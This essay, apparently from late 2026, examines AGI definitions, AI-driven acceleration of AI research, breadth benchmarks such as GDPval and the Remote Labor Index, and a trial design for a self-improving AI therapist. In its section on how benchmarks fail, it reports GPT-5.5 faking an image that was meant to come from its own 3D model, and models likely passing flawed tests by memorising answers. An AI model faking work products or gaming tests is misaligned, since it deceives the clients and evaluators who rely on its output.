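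OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that, under human direction, completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the system's successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention. The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that OpenAI's next goal is an AI researcher by March 2028.

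These figures don't show whether the models speed up research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarizes the threshold for this in Anthropic's safety policy. Meeting it requires that Anthropic observe or expect its AI's overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Automated research, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs, must also be a plausible cause. In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (a safety report published with the model) reported no sustained twofold acceleration, but put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more.

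Later estimates were higher. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, and published its findings on 5 November. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the main figures. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, the speed-up was 1.9 times, compared with 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, which did not include the newest unreleased models. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. On a simple reading, if the pace doubled, AI added 80 percentage points to the old pace and everything else added 20.

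Anthropic's employees reported much larger gains, estimating in informal polls that the latest internal model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence. The two figures don't necessarily conflict. If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the other 45% unchanged, the whole job takes 0.45 + 0.55/12, or about half as long as before.

Outsiders can't properly check METR's conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. The acceleration is therefore probably real, but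 the factor of two is uncertain.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold, partly because the threshold covers expected as well as observed progress. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this investigation, concluded from the report that Anthropic had crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already done so. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models". Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, said that this model had not met the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain.

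None of this yet amounts to self-directed improvement in the role. METR found that Anthropic's researchers used the models mainly as assistants, though it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish described METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. People and models together are getting better at AI research, but people still do part of the work that a self-directed system would have to do itself.

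A doubled pace also doesn't show that the gains compound. If AI doubles the pace once, a company keeps making two years of progress every year. If the pace doubles again after each year's worth of progress, successive steps take 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and so on, and any number of them would fit into two years. Real research would hit some limit before then. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion. Cotra thinks a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year, but only if the acceleration compounds.

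Even compounding gains might not reach every profession at the same speed. METR's estimate comes largely from tasks with answers that are easy to check, and Lorica considers it unclear how far the estimate applies to more complex work. An AI system doing research could take one night to invent a better way to learn from therapy sessions, but finding out whether clients recovered would still take about 38 weeks, with twelve weeks of treatment and a six-month follow-up.

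An AI that builds a good AI therapist has shown only that it can do AI research, just as building AlphaZero did not make its engineers chess champions. If the AI could instead rework itself, take a job in a clinic and keep improving there while still being able to do research, it would meet the transfer condition. AI research would be its means of learning the new role.

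## How imperfect a system may be and still qualify

An AI therapist can be imperfect in at least three ways. It may be worse than the best human therapists at everything. It may be uneven across its duties, for example excellent with panic attacks and hopeless with grief. Or it may do good work nearly all the time but occasionally harm someone, for example by failing to notice that a client is planning suicide. The definitions of AGI treat these faults differently:

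| Definition | Below the best humans | Uneven across duties | Occasionally harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Allowed, if "humans" means ordinary workers | Allowed, if it wins at "most" work | No rule against it |
| DeepMind's Competent AGI | Allowed | Allowed on a minority of tasks | No rule against it |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Allowed | Not allowed, since a full score requires all ten domains | Loses points for making things up |
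| Goldfeder and colleagues | Allowed only while it is learning | Allowed | No rule against it |
| Self-improvement in one role and then in another | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, unless harm counts against performance |

Unevenness is the hardest of these faults to judge because AI systems are uneven in different ways from people. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* predicts that they will mix real insight with errors that few humans would make, even within one area. For example, an AI lawyer may cite an invented case in a brilliant brief, whereas a human lawyer who writes that well has almost certainly checked that the cases exist. Supervisors usually spot weak work by its general quality, so they are more likely to miss such an error, and the unevenness then leads to harm.

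### Which humans to compare a system with

Definitions of AGI use at least four human standards: the median adult, the well-educated adult, the competent professional and the best expert. The median adult is a poor standard for professional work because most adults have never treated a client or drafted a lease, so a system could beat them at both and still be useless. The well-educated adult is a better standard for school subjects than for therapy. The competent professional is closest to what a client would accept, but somebody has to decide whether trainees count. The best-expert standard matters most for scientific discoveries, but nobody is the best expert in every field.

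Each standard becomes much harder to meet when it applies to every ability at once. If ten abilities were unrelated, only 1 in 1,024 adults (½¹⁰) would reach the median in all ten. Only one in ten billion would be in the top tenth for all ten, and fewer than ten billion people are alive. Human abilities tend to go together, so the real shares would be higher, but even the median standard would exclude more than half of adults.

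Some people argue that a definition is bad if it excludes most humans, because humans are the standard example of general intelligence. One such definition requires a system to do anything any human can do, so the system would have to match Einstein at physics and the best living lawyer at law. People who use this definition can say that AI is far from "human level" even though almost every human also falls far short of the standard.

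The usual reply is that the term AGI was meant for systems with large effects on the world. Science, industry and war depend on work that most people can't do, and the people who warned about AGI meant machines that could do it. Gubrud's 1997 definition, which grew out of his worry about arms races, supports this reading.

However, a system that only meets the standard of an ordinary adult could still have large effects, provided that the standard includes the ability to learn. As Patel suggested, copies of such a system could each learn a different job. If the copies couldn't learn, they would all have the same gaps.

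### The claim that human-level AI is already here

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in Nature in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues answer yes. They informally define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. According to Johnson, who reported on the comment for the University of California, they don't require perfection, mastery of every subject, a human-like way of thinking, or superhuman ability. Eddy Keming Chen, the philosopher who led the work, says that current language models have general intelligence insofar as individual humans do.

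They assess the evidence in three tiers. The lowest is ordinary conversation. In a 2025 study, judges took the model GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. The next tier is expert work, such as winning gold medals in olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. They think the best models have reached both tiers. The top tier is revolutionary discovery, which they don't require because few humans achieve it.

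The comment also rejects two requirements that matter to learning definitions, efficient learning and autonomy. Readers quote both passages in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a discussion on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. On efficiency, Chen and colleagues argue that a chess master who needed ten years to reach a level is as good as one who needed a single year. The two do play equally well, but on Chollet's definition the faster learner is more intelligent, so the example assumes the point in dispute. On autonomy, they compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which only answered questions but would still count as intelligent. An oracle doesn't look for its own faults, however, so even if they are right about breadth, they have not shown that current systems can direct their own improvement.

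The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published a short reply in Nature with Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro. In the longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they argue that high benchmark scores don't show that a system is flexible and reliable in the real world. Their best evidence is a comparison of how people and models judge the reliability of news sources. The two often reached the same verdict, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgement and the models tended to answer confidently. An AI therapist with this fault wouldn't reliably refer clients to someone else when it should.

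The economic evidence from Marcus and colleagues is weaker. It includes 2023 studies of which workplace tasks AI could do, and a forecast that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. We can learn little from either about the systems of 2026. Marcus and colleagues also object that the models depend on people to set tasks and check results. This is still partly true, given how often OpenAI's research system needs human help.

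Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, another reply in Nature, objects to treating both people and models as black boxes to be judged by their outputs. Engineers built the models and know that they work by predicting the next token, which Vannacci thinks explains their behaviour without reference to intelligence. But knowing the general mechanism doesn't explain how a model solves a particular problem. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the comment, says researchers lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged. Vannacci's argument would also be odd if applied to people, since a complete theory of the brain would not show that people lack intelligence.

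In the Daily Nous discussion, Tim Maudlin makes a better version of this objection. We can usually tell real fruit at a glance, but a glance is not enough once we know that people have been making convincing imitations. Likewise, good answers are weaker evidence of intelligence when they come from a machine that engineers trained to produce them. This is a reason to ask for more evidence, such as success on unfamiliar problems, though Maudlin doubts that any output would be enough. Daniel Story points out that the comment defines general intelligence by what humans can do, but dismisses the demand for a body as a bias towards humans. *Turing cycles* (2026) similarly criticises the comment for moving from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as though they were the same thing.

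Chen and colleagues are right that AGI need not be perfect. Their case is weaker on uneven ability, because they accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary and so don't specify how many tasks a system can fail and still count as able to do "almost all" of them.

### A lower start and a steeper slope

Suppose two AI therapists each see 100 new clients a month, and their score is the number they help. System A scores 70 and stays there. System B's score after t months is:

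90 − 40 × 0.9^t

B starts at 50, and the gap between its score and 90 shrinks by a tenth each month. It reaches 68.7 after six months and 70.9 after seven, so it overtakes A during the seventh month. If we use each system's score at the start of a month for the whole month, B will have helped about 69 fewer clients than A after seven months. B's total passes A's after 17 months, at 1,197 clients to 1,190. A service that will close after a year should choose A, which would help 47 more people in that time. Over three years, B would help about 329 more.

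These totals don't show that B's early clients get worse help while it learns to serve later ones better. Clients who come in the first month have a 50% chance of being helped instead of 70%, and most of them will have left by the time B is good at the job. Clients of human trainees face the same problem, and training clinics try to limit it by supervising the trainees, giving them easier cases and telling clients that they are seeing a student. Unlike a human trainee, B can be copied by its owner once it has learned the job, so the next clinic needn't go through the bad months. That doesn't help the early clients, who should at least know before they agree to see B that it is still learning and less likely to help them.

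A rising score also doesn't mean that a system is getting safer. Suppose B helps 50 clients and harms one in its first month, but two years later helps 87 and harms three. Its score has risen by 37 points, but it has become more dangerous. Subtracting the harmed clients from the score would barely change the result, and the people it harmed gain nothing from the others' recovery. A service therefore needs a separate safety standard, such as a maximum rate of serious harm, that the system must meet from the start.

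Learning on the job can't replace this floor because the worst situations are rare. If one client in 1,000 has a given kind of emergency, a system with 100 new clients a month will see one about every ten months. It would take years to learn from its mistakes, and each mistake could kill someone. Still, the floor is a condition for letting a system treat people, and probably doesn't belong in a definition of AGI, since a surgeon who operates while drunk is dangerous but still has general intelligence.

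### Whether human professionals keep improving

The learning view appeals partly because we expect new therapists and teachers to get better with practice. The evidence on therapists is discouraging. In *Do psychotherapists improve with time and experience?*, Goldberg, Rousmaniere and colleagues (2016) followed 170 therapists and 6,591 patients at an American university's counselling centre. The data covered almost five years for the average therapist and nearly 18 years for one. Patients filled in a questionnaire about their symptoms before each session, and the therapists could see the answers.

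The average patient improved by 0.94 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely patients' scores vary, which is about as much as in clinical trials. But the improvement shrank by 0.012 for each year of the therapist's experience, which Goldberg and colleagues translate as one fewer success per 148 patients each year. This tiny decline remained after they allowed for how ill the patients were at the start, how long treatment lasted, and the therapists' age and caseload. Only 52% of patients got better by more than measurement error could explain, so the therapists still had room to improve.

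Results trended upwards for 67 of the therapists, or 39%. Individual trends are noisy, and about half would point upwards by chance even if nobody had changed, so this doesn't mean that 39% really improved. However, fewer patients left before the third session as their therapists gained experience. Goldberg and colleagues also cite research showing that therapists tend to overestimate their own effectiveness and miss cases that are going badly, so therapists' sense that they are improving is poor evidence that they are.

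Later studies mostly found that experience had no effect. FORRT's *Do psychotherapists improve with time and experience?*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists a 2022 study by Germer and colleagues that found largely no link between experience and results. *A secondary analysis investigating therapist-effects in a guided internet-based intervention for adults* found that, in online treatment for depression, the number of clients a therapist had already treated made almost no difference to whether clients dropped out or improved meaningfully. In one of its trials, average improvement fell by 0.58 points on a 27-point depression scale for every 100 earlier clients, while in another it barely changed.

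In the Society of Clinical Psychology's *Do psychotherapists improve with time and experience?*, Goldberg and two co-authors describe an agency where individual therapists improved slightly over time. Supervisors routinely reviewed clients' results, and staff met an outside consultant every two weeks to discuss cases that weren't progressing and choose skills to practise. This is a single agency with no comparison group, but it suggests that therapists need help working out what to change as well as seeing their clients' results. By the strict standard for self-directed improvement, some of the credit belongs to the supervisors and the consultant.

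Teachers do better, at least early in their careers. *Productivity Returns to Experience in the Teacher Labor Market* (Papay and Kraft, 2014) uses nine years of test scores from a large school district in the southern United States, covering more than 3,500 teachers of grades four to eight. It compares each teacher with the same teacher in other years, so the results don't depend on whether the best teachers leave. Over the first five years, teachers' contribution to their pupils' scores rose by about 0.08 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.05 in reading. The gain in mathematics would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd.

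What happens later is less clear, because teachers gain a year of experience with each calendar year. If a teacher's results rise, the cause may be experience or something that helped every class that year, such as a new textbook. One earlier method assumes that teachers stop improving after ten years and treats any later gains as a district-wide trend. If veterans really gain 0.01 a year, this method understates every teacher's yearly gain by 0.01. In one of Papay and Kraft's simulations, it understated improvement over 30 years by nearly 40%. Their own method assumes instead that each year's new teachers are equally good on average.

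With the real data, most methods showed teachers improving somewhat after their first five years, especially in mathematics. By one method's estimate, mathematics teachers improve as fast in their 30th year as in their third, while another method showed no improvement in reading after year three. Papay and Kraft (2016) estimate that pupils score 0.10 standard deviations higher in mathematics with a teacher who has ten years' experience than with the same teacher as a novice, so most of that gain probably comes in the first five years. These are averages, and Kraft and Papay (2014), in *Can Professional Environments in Schools Promote Teacher Development?*, found that improvement varies widely between teachers and between schools.

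None of this shows whether lawyers improve. Their results would be harder to compare over a career, because better lawyers may attract more difficult cases and many disputes end in private settlements.

A definition of AGI that required steady improvement at work would exclude the average therapist in the 2016 study, though nobody would conclude that these therapists lack general intelligence. It would eventually exclude System B too, because after two years the system gains only about 0.3 points a month. System B would therefore stop qualifying at about the time it became good at the job.

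A defender of the learning view can reply that these therapists could still learn another job. If they retrained as teachers, they would probably improve quickly at first, as new teachers do. This is a good reply, but it changes the requirement from continued improvement to the ability to improve when there is something new to learn. The fair test for a system that is already good at its job is then to move it to an unfamiliar role.

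If the mediocre AI therapist improved for two years by its own efforts, it would also have done something that the average human therapist in the study did not.

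## How breadth is tested, and what the tests say of the systems of 2026

Nobody can test an AI system in every human job, so breadth tests rely on samples. Testers choose some occupations, have experienced people write a few tasks for each and grade the results, and combine the grades into one score. These choices affect what the score means.

### GDPval: tasks from 44 occupations

OpenAI built *GDPval*, one of the best-known tests of this kind, and named it after gross domestic product. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. From each, they chose up to five occupations with the highest total wages, provided that at least 60% of the work was digital. People in the resulting 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

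Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in all. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a finished piece of work such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. The work takes an expert about seven hours on average. Graders from the same occupation see the expert's version and the model's without labels, and decide which is better or call it a tie. The model's score is the share of comparisons that it wins or ties. Removing the labels didn't always hide which version was the model's, since xAI's model Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

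In the first results, on 220 of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 came top with 47.6%. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, made up of 60% wins and 14% ties, according to Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*

The 44 occupations in OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) include lawyers but not teachers or therapists. The closest listed occupation to either is "child, family, and school social workers". The results for lawyers rest on only 30 tasks, five of which are in the set of 220.

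Every occupation supplies the same number of tasks, so a concierge's work counts as much as a lawyer's, regardless of how many people do each job or what they earn. A test of "most economically valuable work", the phrase in OpenAI's charter, would have to weight the occupations differently. The average can also hide very poor results in some occupations, just as a high total can hide a zero in one of Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains.

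Two experts who compared the same pair of documents agreed only about 71% of the time. When other experts re-examined a sample of GPT-5's losses, they preferred the model's version in 23% of cases, so a gap of a few points between two models may not mean much. They also judged roughly 3% of the losses catastrophic, which could mean a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. Such a loss counts the same in the score as a report that was slightly less detailed than the expert's.

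### The Remote Labor Index: whole freelance projects

Another test, the *Remote Labor Index*, uses work that clients had already paid for. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought most of the projects from freelancers, complete with the client's brief, the files and the finished work. The 240 projects include 3D product models, animated advertisements, floor plans and music. They took the freelancers 29 hours on average, although half took 11.5 hours or less. Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

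The best system in the first round, an agent called Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Many failures were basic, such as files that wouldn't open or an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

In mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. (The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1%.) Better models probably account for much of the rise, but the testers also gave the newer systems more time and resources. Brand and Burnham report that the first systems had an hour for each project. The newer ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent that criticised the work until the first had fixed it. Fable 5 could also spend $150 on each project, while the other models could spend $50, because it costs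 more for the same amount of text.

In February 2026, the top score was 74% on GDPval and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. Both tests count work that is at least as good as the professional's, so the pass mark explains little of this gap. Brand and Burnham point to the length of the index's freelance projects and to the models' weakness with images, sound and video. The Center for AI Safety later found that models did no worse on the freelance projects that had taken people longest, which supports the second explanation. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, which language models do well. Both scores depend too heavily on the kind of work sampled to serve as estimates of how much human work AI can do.

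Therapy and teaching are missing from the Remote Labor Index too. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that require interaction with the client, giving tutoring as an example. They also excluded work that testers can judge only after a wait, which would rule out therapy even if it required no interaction.

### Why a high task score is not enough for a role

Suppose an AI lawyer defends a tenant against eviction. The case takes 20 steps, including working out the deadline, reading the lease and checking the landlord's notice, and the lawyer has to get every one of them right. If it succeeds at each step 95% of the time, and a mistake at one step makes a mistake at another neither more nor less likely, the share of cases with no mistakes is:

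0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

Only about 36% of cases are free of error. To raise that share to 95%, the lawyer would have to succeed at each step about 99.7% of the time.

Real mistakes are rarely independent, and this can leave more cases free of error. If all the mistakes fell in the same 5% of cases, the other 95% would have none. The lawyer could also check its own work. If it caught and corrected half of its mistakes, its success rate at each step would rise to 97.5%, and about 60% of cases would be free of error. A client can't work out from a task average how many cases will go well, because the average doesn't measure how mistakes cluster or how many the lawyer corrects.

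A similar gap appears in tests of longer tasks. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* covers 122 professional tasks from 55 industries. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 73.1%, which presumably includes partial credit, but passes 42.6% of the tasks. Google's later Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest pass rate, 45.9%, which is four more tasks than Astra passes.

Sampled tasks also mostly leave out some parts of professional work, such as relationships that last for months. A GDPval task ends when the model hands over its work, but a therapist's tenth session depends on the previous nine. OpenAI concedes that GDPval doesn't cover revising a brief after the client has commented on it, or talking to the client to find out whether a brief is what they need. Patwardhan and colleagues tested part of this by cutting the instructions to 42% of their original length. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled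 to work out the context.

Performance on short tasks may not be a good guide to performance on longer ones. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares AI models, runs its own version of GDPval and a test built on multi-week projects with many linked tasks and thousands of files. Astra rated about 90 points higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the long projects, but about 45 points lower on GDPval. On the usual scale for such ratings, Astra would win about 63% of direct comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol on the long projects and about 44% on GDPval.

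Facts also change while work is under way. A tenant may lose her job halfway through the case, or a court may reinterpret the law. The facts in a sampled task stay as they were when its author wrote it, so the task can become easier as time passes. Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of GDPval's public tasks are set at a time that has since passed. One requires an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a model can now look up what happened.

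Finally, somebody has to answer for the result. On GDPval's tasks, GPT-5 worked about 90 times as fast as the experts, but an expert who was responsible for the work would have to check it and redo whatever wasn't good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the expected time for this as:

time = M + R + (1 − w)H

For GPT-5, the model's time per task (M) was about 4.5 minutes, the expert's time to review its work (R) was 109 minutes, the share of tasks where the work was good enough (w) was 0.39, and the expert's time to do the task alone (H) was 404 minutes. The total is 360 minutes, so the expert finishes only 1.12 times as fast as without the model. With the later score of 74% and the same review time, the expert would finish about 1.8 times as fast. The estimate does not account for catastrophic mistakes that the reviewer misses.

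### How breadth tests fail

A test is no longer useful for comparing the best models once they all score close to the maximum, a problem known as saturation. This has happened to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. Companies quoted their scores on it for years, and by June 2026, according to Digital Applied (2026), Fable 5 had reached 95.0%.

Audits in 2026 found that SWE-bench Verified also had leaked problems and faulty grading. A leak raises scores because a model may have seen the answers in training. Faulty grading can lower scores by rejecting correct solutions, but the combination can make a high score suspicious. Suppose the automatic checks reject every proper solution to 50 of the 500 problems. A programmer who solved every problem properly without having seen the expected answers would score 90%. A model that scored 95% must have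 passed at least 25 of the faulty problems, most likely because it remembered the answers.

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are less exposed to leaks because their owners keep most of the tasks private. Grading is a bigger worry. Human graders are slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it matched the human verdicts on older models. It was far too lenient on newer ones. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed only 6.25%, and it gave Claude Opus 4.8 more than double the score that humans did. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that was supposed to come from its 3D model. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right software to notice this, which AI agents still do badly. The AI judge did rank the models correctly, so it may still be useful for comparing them.

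Scores also depend on how testers set up a test. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, while Artificial Analysis got 69% with its own version. Both figures could be right, but a claim that Astra can do a certain percentage of office work means little without a description of the test.

### Whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI

These problems became more pressing when OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. At the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might one day date the creation of AGI to "about this time" and perhaps to this model, as Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports. He was more direct in an interview with the newsletter Stratechery, saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived" and, according to Entrepreneur's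 *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story*, added that 400,000 graphics processors were coming online next. Nvidia sells those processors, so he had a financial interest in the claim.

Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that the launch materials contained no formal claim of AGI. They mainly presented test results, such as the scores in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* of 98% on very hard mathematics problems and 100% on a test of hacking skill.

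Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) summarises Gary Marcus's reply. He argued that announcing AGI without first defining it muddies the debate. He accepted that Astra had made important progress in areas such as programming, but thought it still fell short of the usual definitions, and repeated his objection to treating benchmark scores as proof of general ability. He also referred to a test he had proposed with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, in which success at eight or more of ten very different tasks would count as strong evidence of generality. Marcus and Brundage set the tasks and pass mark in advance, as Aguilera Briones recommends, but their test doesn't measure whether a system could learn the tasks it fails.

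The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), published a week after the launch, observes that neither Brockman nor Huang offered a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. The society, which represents researchers in the field, therefore assessed Astra against the tests that researchers had proposed, from Turing's imitation game onwards. It warned against crediting Astra with other systems' results. For example, a more capable internal model produced OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow, and Astra helped to formalise and check it. For the imitation game, the society could cite only results from earlier GPT models.

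It concluded, according to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*, that the published evidence does not yet support the claim that Astra is AGI. Diario TI also reports that Forrester reached the opposite verdict by judging Astra on learning, collaboration and building tools. Forrester acknowledged, however, that Astra's learning lasted only for a session and that it still collaborated unreliably.

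Two researchers who helped found the field were also unconvinced. Ben Goertzel told Musser that Astra did nothing he couldn't have done himself, only faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. Being only faster than a person wouldn't count against Astra under most breadth definitions, and few of them mention creativity. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would learn and reason better than people after reading much less than they do, whereas today's models need much of the internet.

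The table applies the main definitions to Astra. "No test run" means nobody has published a test of Astra that covers what the definition requires.

| Definition | Evidence on Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | 72.6% on a test of computer use, but no comparison with workers across most of the economy | Not shown |
| Nilsson's employment test | No test run | Unknown, but many of the jobs are physical |
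| DeepMind's Competent AGI | Strong results in several fields, but DeepMind's proposal came without a set of tests | Plausible, not shown |
| Legg and Hutter's formula | Nobody can compute the score | No verdict possible |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains | No test run (GPT-5 scored 57 out of 100) | Unknown |
| Chen and colleagues' "almost all" cognitive tasks | They judged that earlier models already qualified | Yes, on their reading |
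| Forrester's definition | Forrester's own assessment | Yes, according to Forrester |
| Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks | Marcus cited the test when he rejected Huang's claim | Not shown |
| Chollet's learning efficiency | 62.7% or 99.9% on the unfamiliar puzzles of ARC-AGI-3, depending on the setup | Promising, not shown |
| Goldfeder and colleagues' adaptable intelligence | No test run | Unknown |
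| Self-improvement in one role and then in another | No test run | Unknown |

Both positive verdicts come from people who wrote the definition and also judged whether a system met it. They could still be right, but others have little reason to rely on them until an independent tester repeats the assessment. The verdict under the charter could change fairly quickly. If OpenAI published Astra's results against human experts in all 44 GDPval occupations, weighted by wages, outsiders could at least see how close it comes to doing "most" of that work.

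The unknowns are not failures, since Astra might do well in all ten domains or turn out to be good at learning a new job. Neither GDPval nor the Remote Labor Index could detect that ability to learn. Detecting it would require letting a system learn from its results on some tasks and then checking whether it did better on later ones.

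## How self-directed improvement in a profession could be tested

The most direct way to test whether an AI system improves itself at a job is to run two identical copies side by side and let only one learn from its cases. If new clients do better with that copy than with the other, the difference is probably due to experience.

### A trial in eight steps

A clinic that offers therapy by chat could run the trial like this:

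1. Fix the role and the outcome measure in advance. The clinic writes down which duties the system has, which clients it must accept and how it will measure success, for example by clients' symptoms six months after treatment. Nobody can then narrow the job or choose a flattering measure after seeing the results.
2. Bar the developer from intervening. Engineers may restart a crashed server, but they may not touch the model, its notes or its instructions, so they can't be the source of any improvement. Clinic staff may tell the system how its clients fared, but not what to change.
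3. Assign new clients at random to the learning copy or the frozen copy. The two groups will then be about equally ill on average, so easier clients or a good year for local jobs can't explain a difference between them. Clients who drop out, or whom a copy refers elsewhere, still count in that copy's results.
4. Judge the outcomes blind. Assessors who don't know which copy treated a client can't favour the one they hope will win. Clients needn't know either, which is easier to arrange than in a trial of human therapists because both copies have the same name and manner.
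5. Repeat the comparison over several rounds. A single gain could come from one easy fix, such as sending appointment reminders.
6. Retest old skills. This catches a system that gets better with teenagers while it forgets how to treat adults.
7. Move the system to an unrelated role, such as tax law, and compare it with a frozen copy there too. This rules out a system that can only learn therapy.
8. Stop if serious harm passes a limit set in advance. This step protects the clients, and it applies from the first day.

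The frozen copy should still keep each client's file until that client leaves. Otherwise the learning copy would do better just by remembering what a client said the week before, which isn't improvement on new cases.

These steps can show that the system improved without its developer's help, but not that it found its own faults. A copy that changed its habits at random and kept whatever seemed to work could also improve. The system should therefore record each fault it finds, the change it makes and the result it expects before the outcomes are known. If it changed its treatment of panic attacks in March, clients with panic attacks who start after March should do better, while clients who come for help with grief should do about as well as before.

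### How many clients the trial needs

Like the AI tutor's check on its new explanation, a small trial can easily miss a real improvement or find one that isn't there. The standard formula for the number of clients each copy needs is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Here d is the gain that the trial should be able to detect, in standard deviations of the outcome measure. The 1.96 limits false alarms, so that two equally good copies would appear to differ only 5% of the time. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, which means that it detects a real gain of size d four times out of five. If the clinic has 50 new clients a week and divides them equally between the copies, the numbers are:

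| Gain (d) | Clients per copy | Weeks of intake |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 392 | 16 |
| 0.1 | 1,568 | 63 |
| 0.05 | 6,272 | 251 |

Halving the gain quadruples the number of clients needed to detect it. A gain of 0.2 would be large, since the average patient in the 2016 study of human therapists improved by 0.94 over the whole treatment.

The 63 weeks cover only intake. With the treatment and follow-up times used earlier, each client's final result arrives about 38 weeks after the first session. If both copies start on the same day, the learning copy will have no final results for the first 38 weeks, and about 60% of its clients will have started by then. Even if it helped the other 40% by 0.1 more than the frozen copy, the average gain across all its clients would be only 0.04, and the trial would need 9,800 clients per copy to detect it.

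A better design separates learning from testing. The system works and learns for a period, for example a year. The clinic then saves a snapshot of it and compares the snapshot with the original, keeping both unchanged during the comparison. For a gain of 0.1, each round would last almost three years: 52 weeks of learning, 63 of intake and 38 of waiting. Twenty clinics of the same size could cut the intake to about three weeks, but they would still have to wait for the last clients' results.

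Several rounds also make the pass mark harder to choose. If the system gains 0.1 in every round, and the trial requires a statistically significant gain in each of three rounds, the system will pass all three only 51% of the time (0.8³). The clinic could instead compare the final version with the original once. The total gain would then be 0.3, which takes only 174 clients per copy to detect. But a system that gained 0.3 in the first year and nothing afterwards would get the same result, so this comparison would not show that each round built on the last.

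Rare harm is even harder to measure. If none of the learning copy's 1,568 clients came to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 520, at the usual 95% confidence level. A clinic that wants a stricter limit needs more clients or other evidence, such as tests with simulated emergencies.

### Why feedback is the hard part

Randomisation and blinding are routine in medicine, but giving the learning copy something reliable to learn from is much harder because, like the people who test it, it needs large samples to detect small effects. To learn whether a new way of opening the first session improves outcomes by 0.1 standard deviations, it has to try the old and new ways on 1,568 clients each. At 25 new clients a week, testing that one change takes more than two years.

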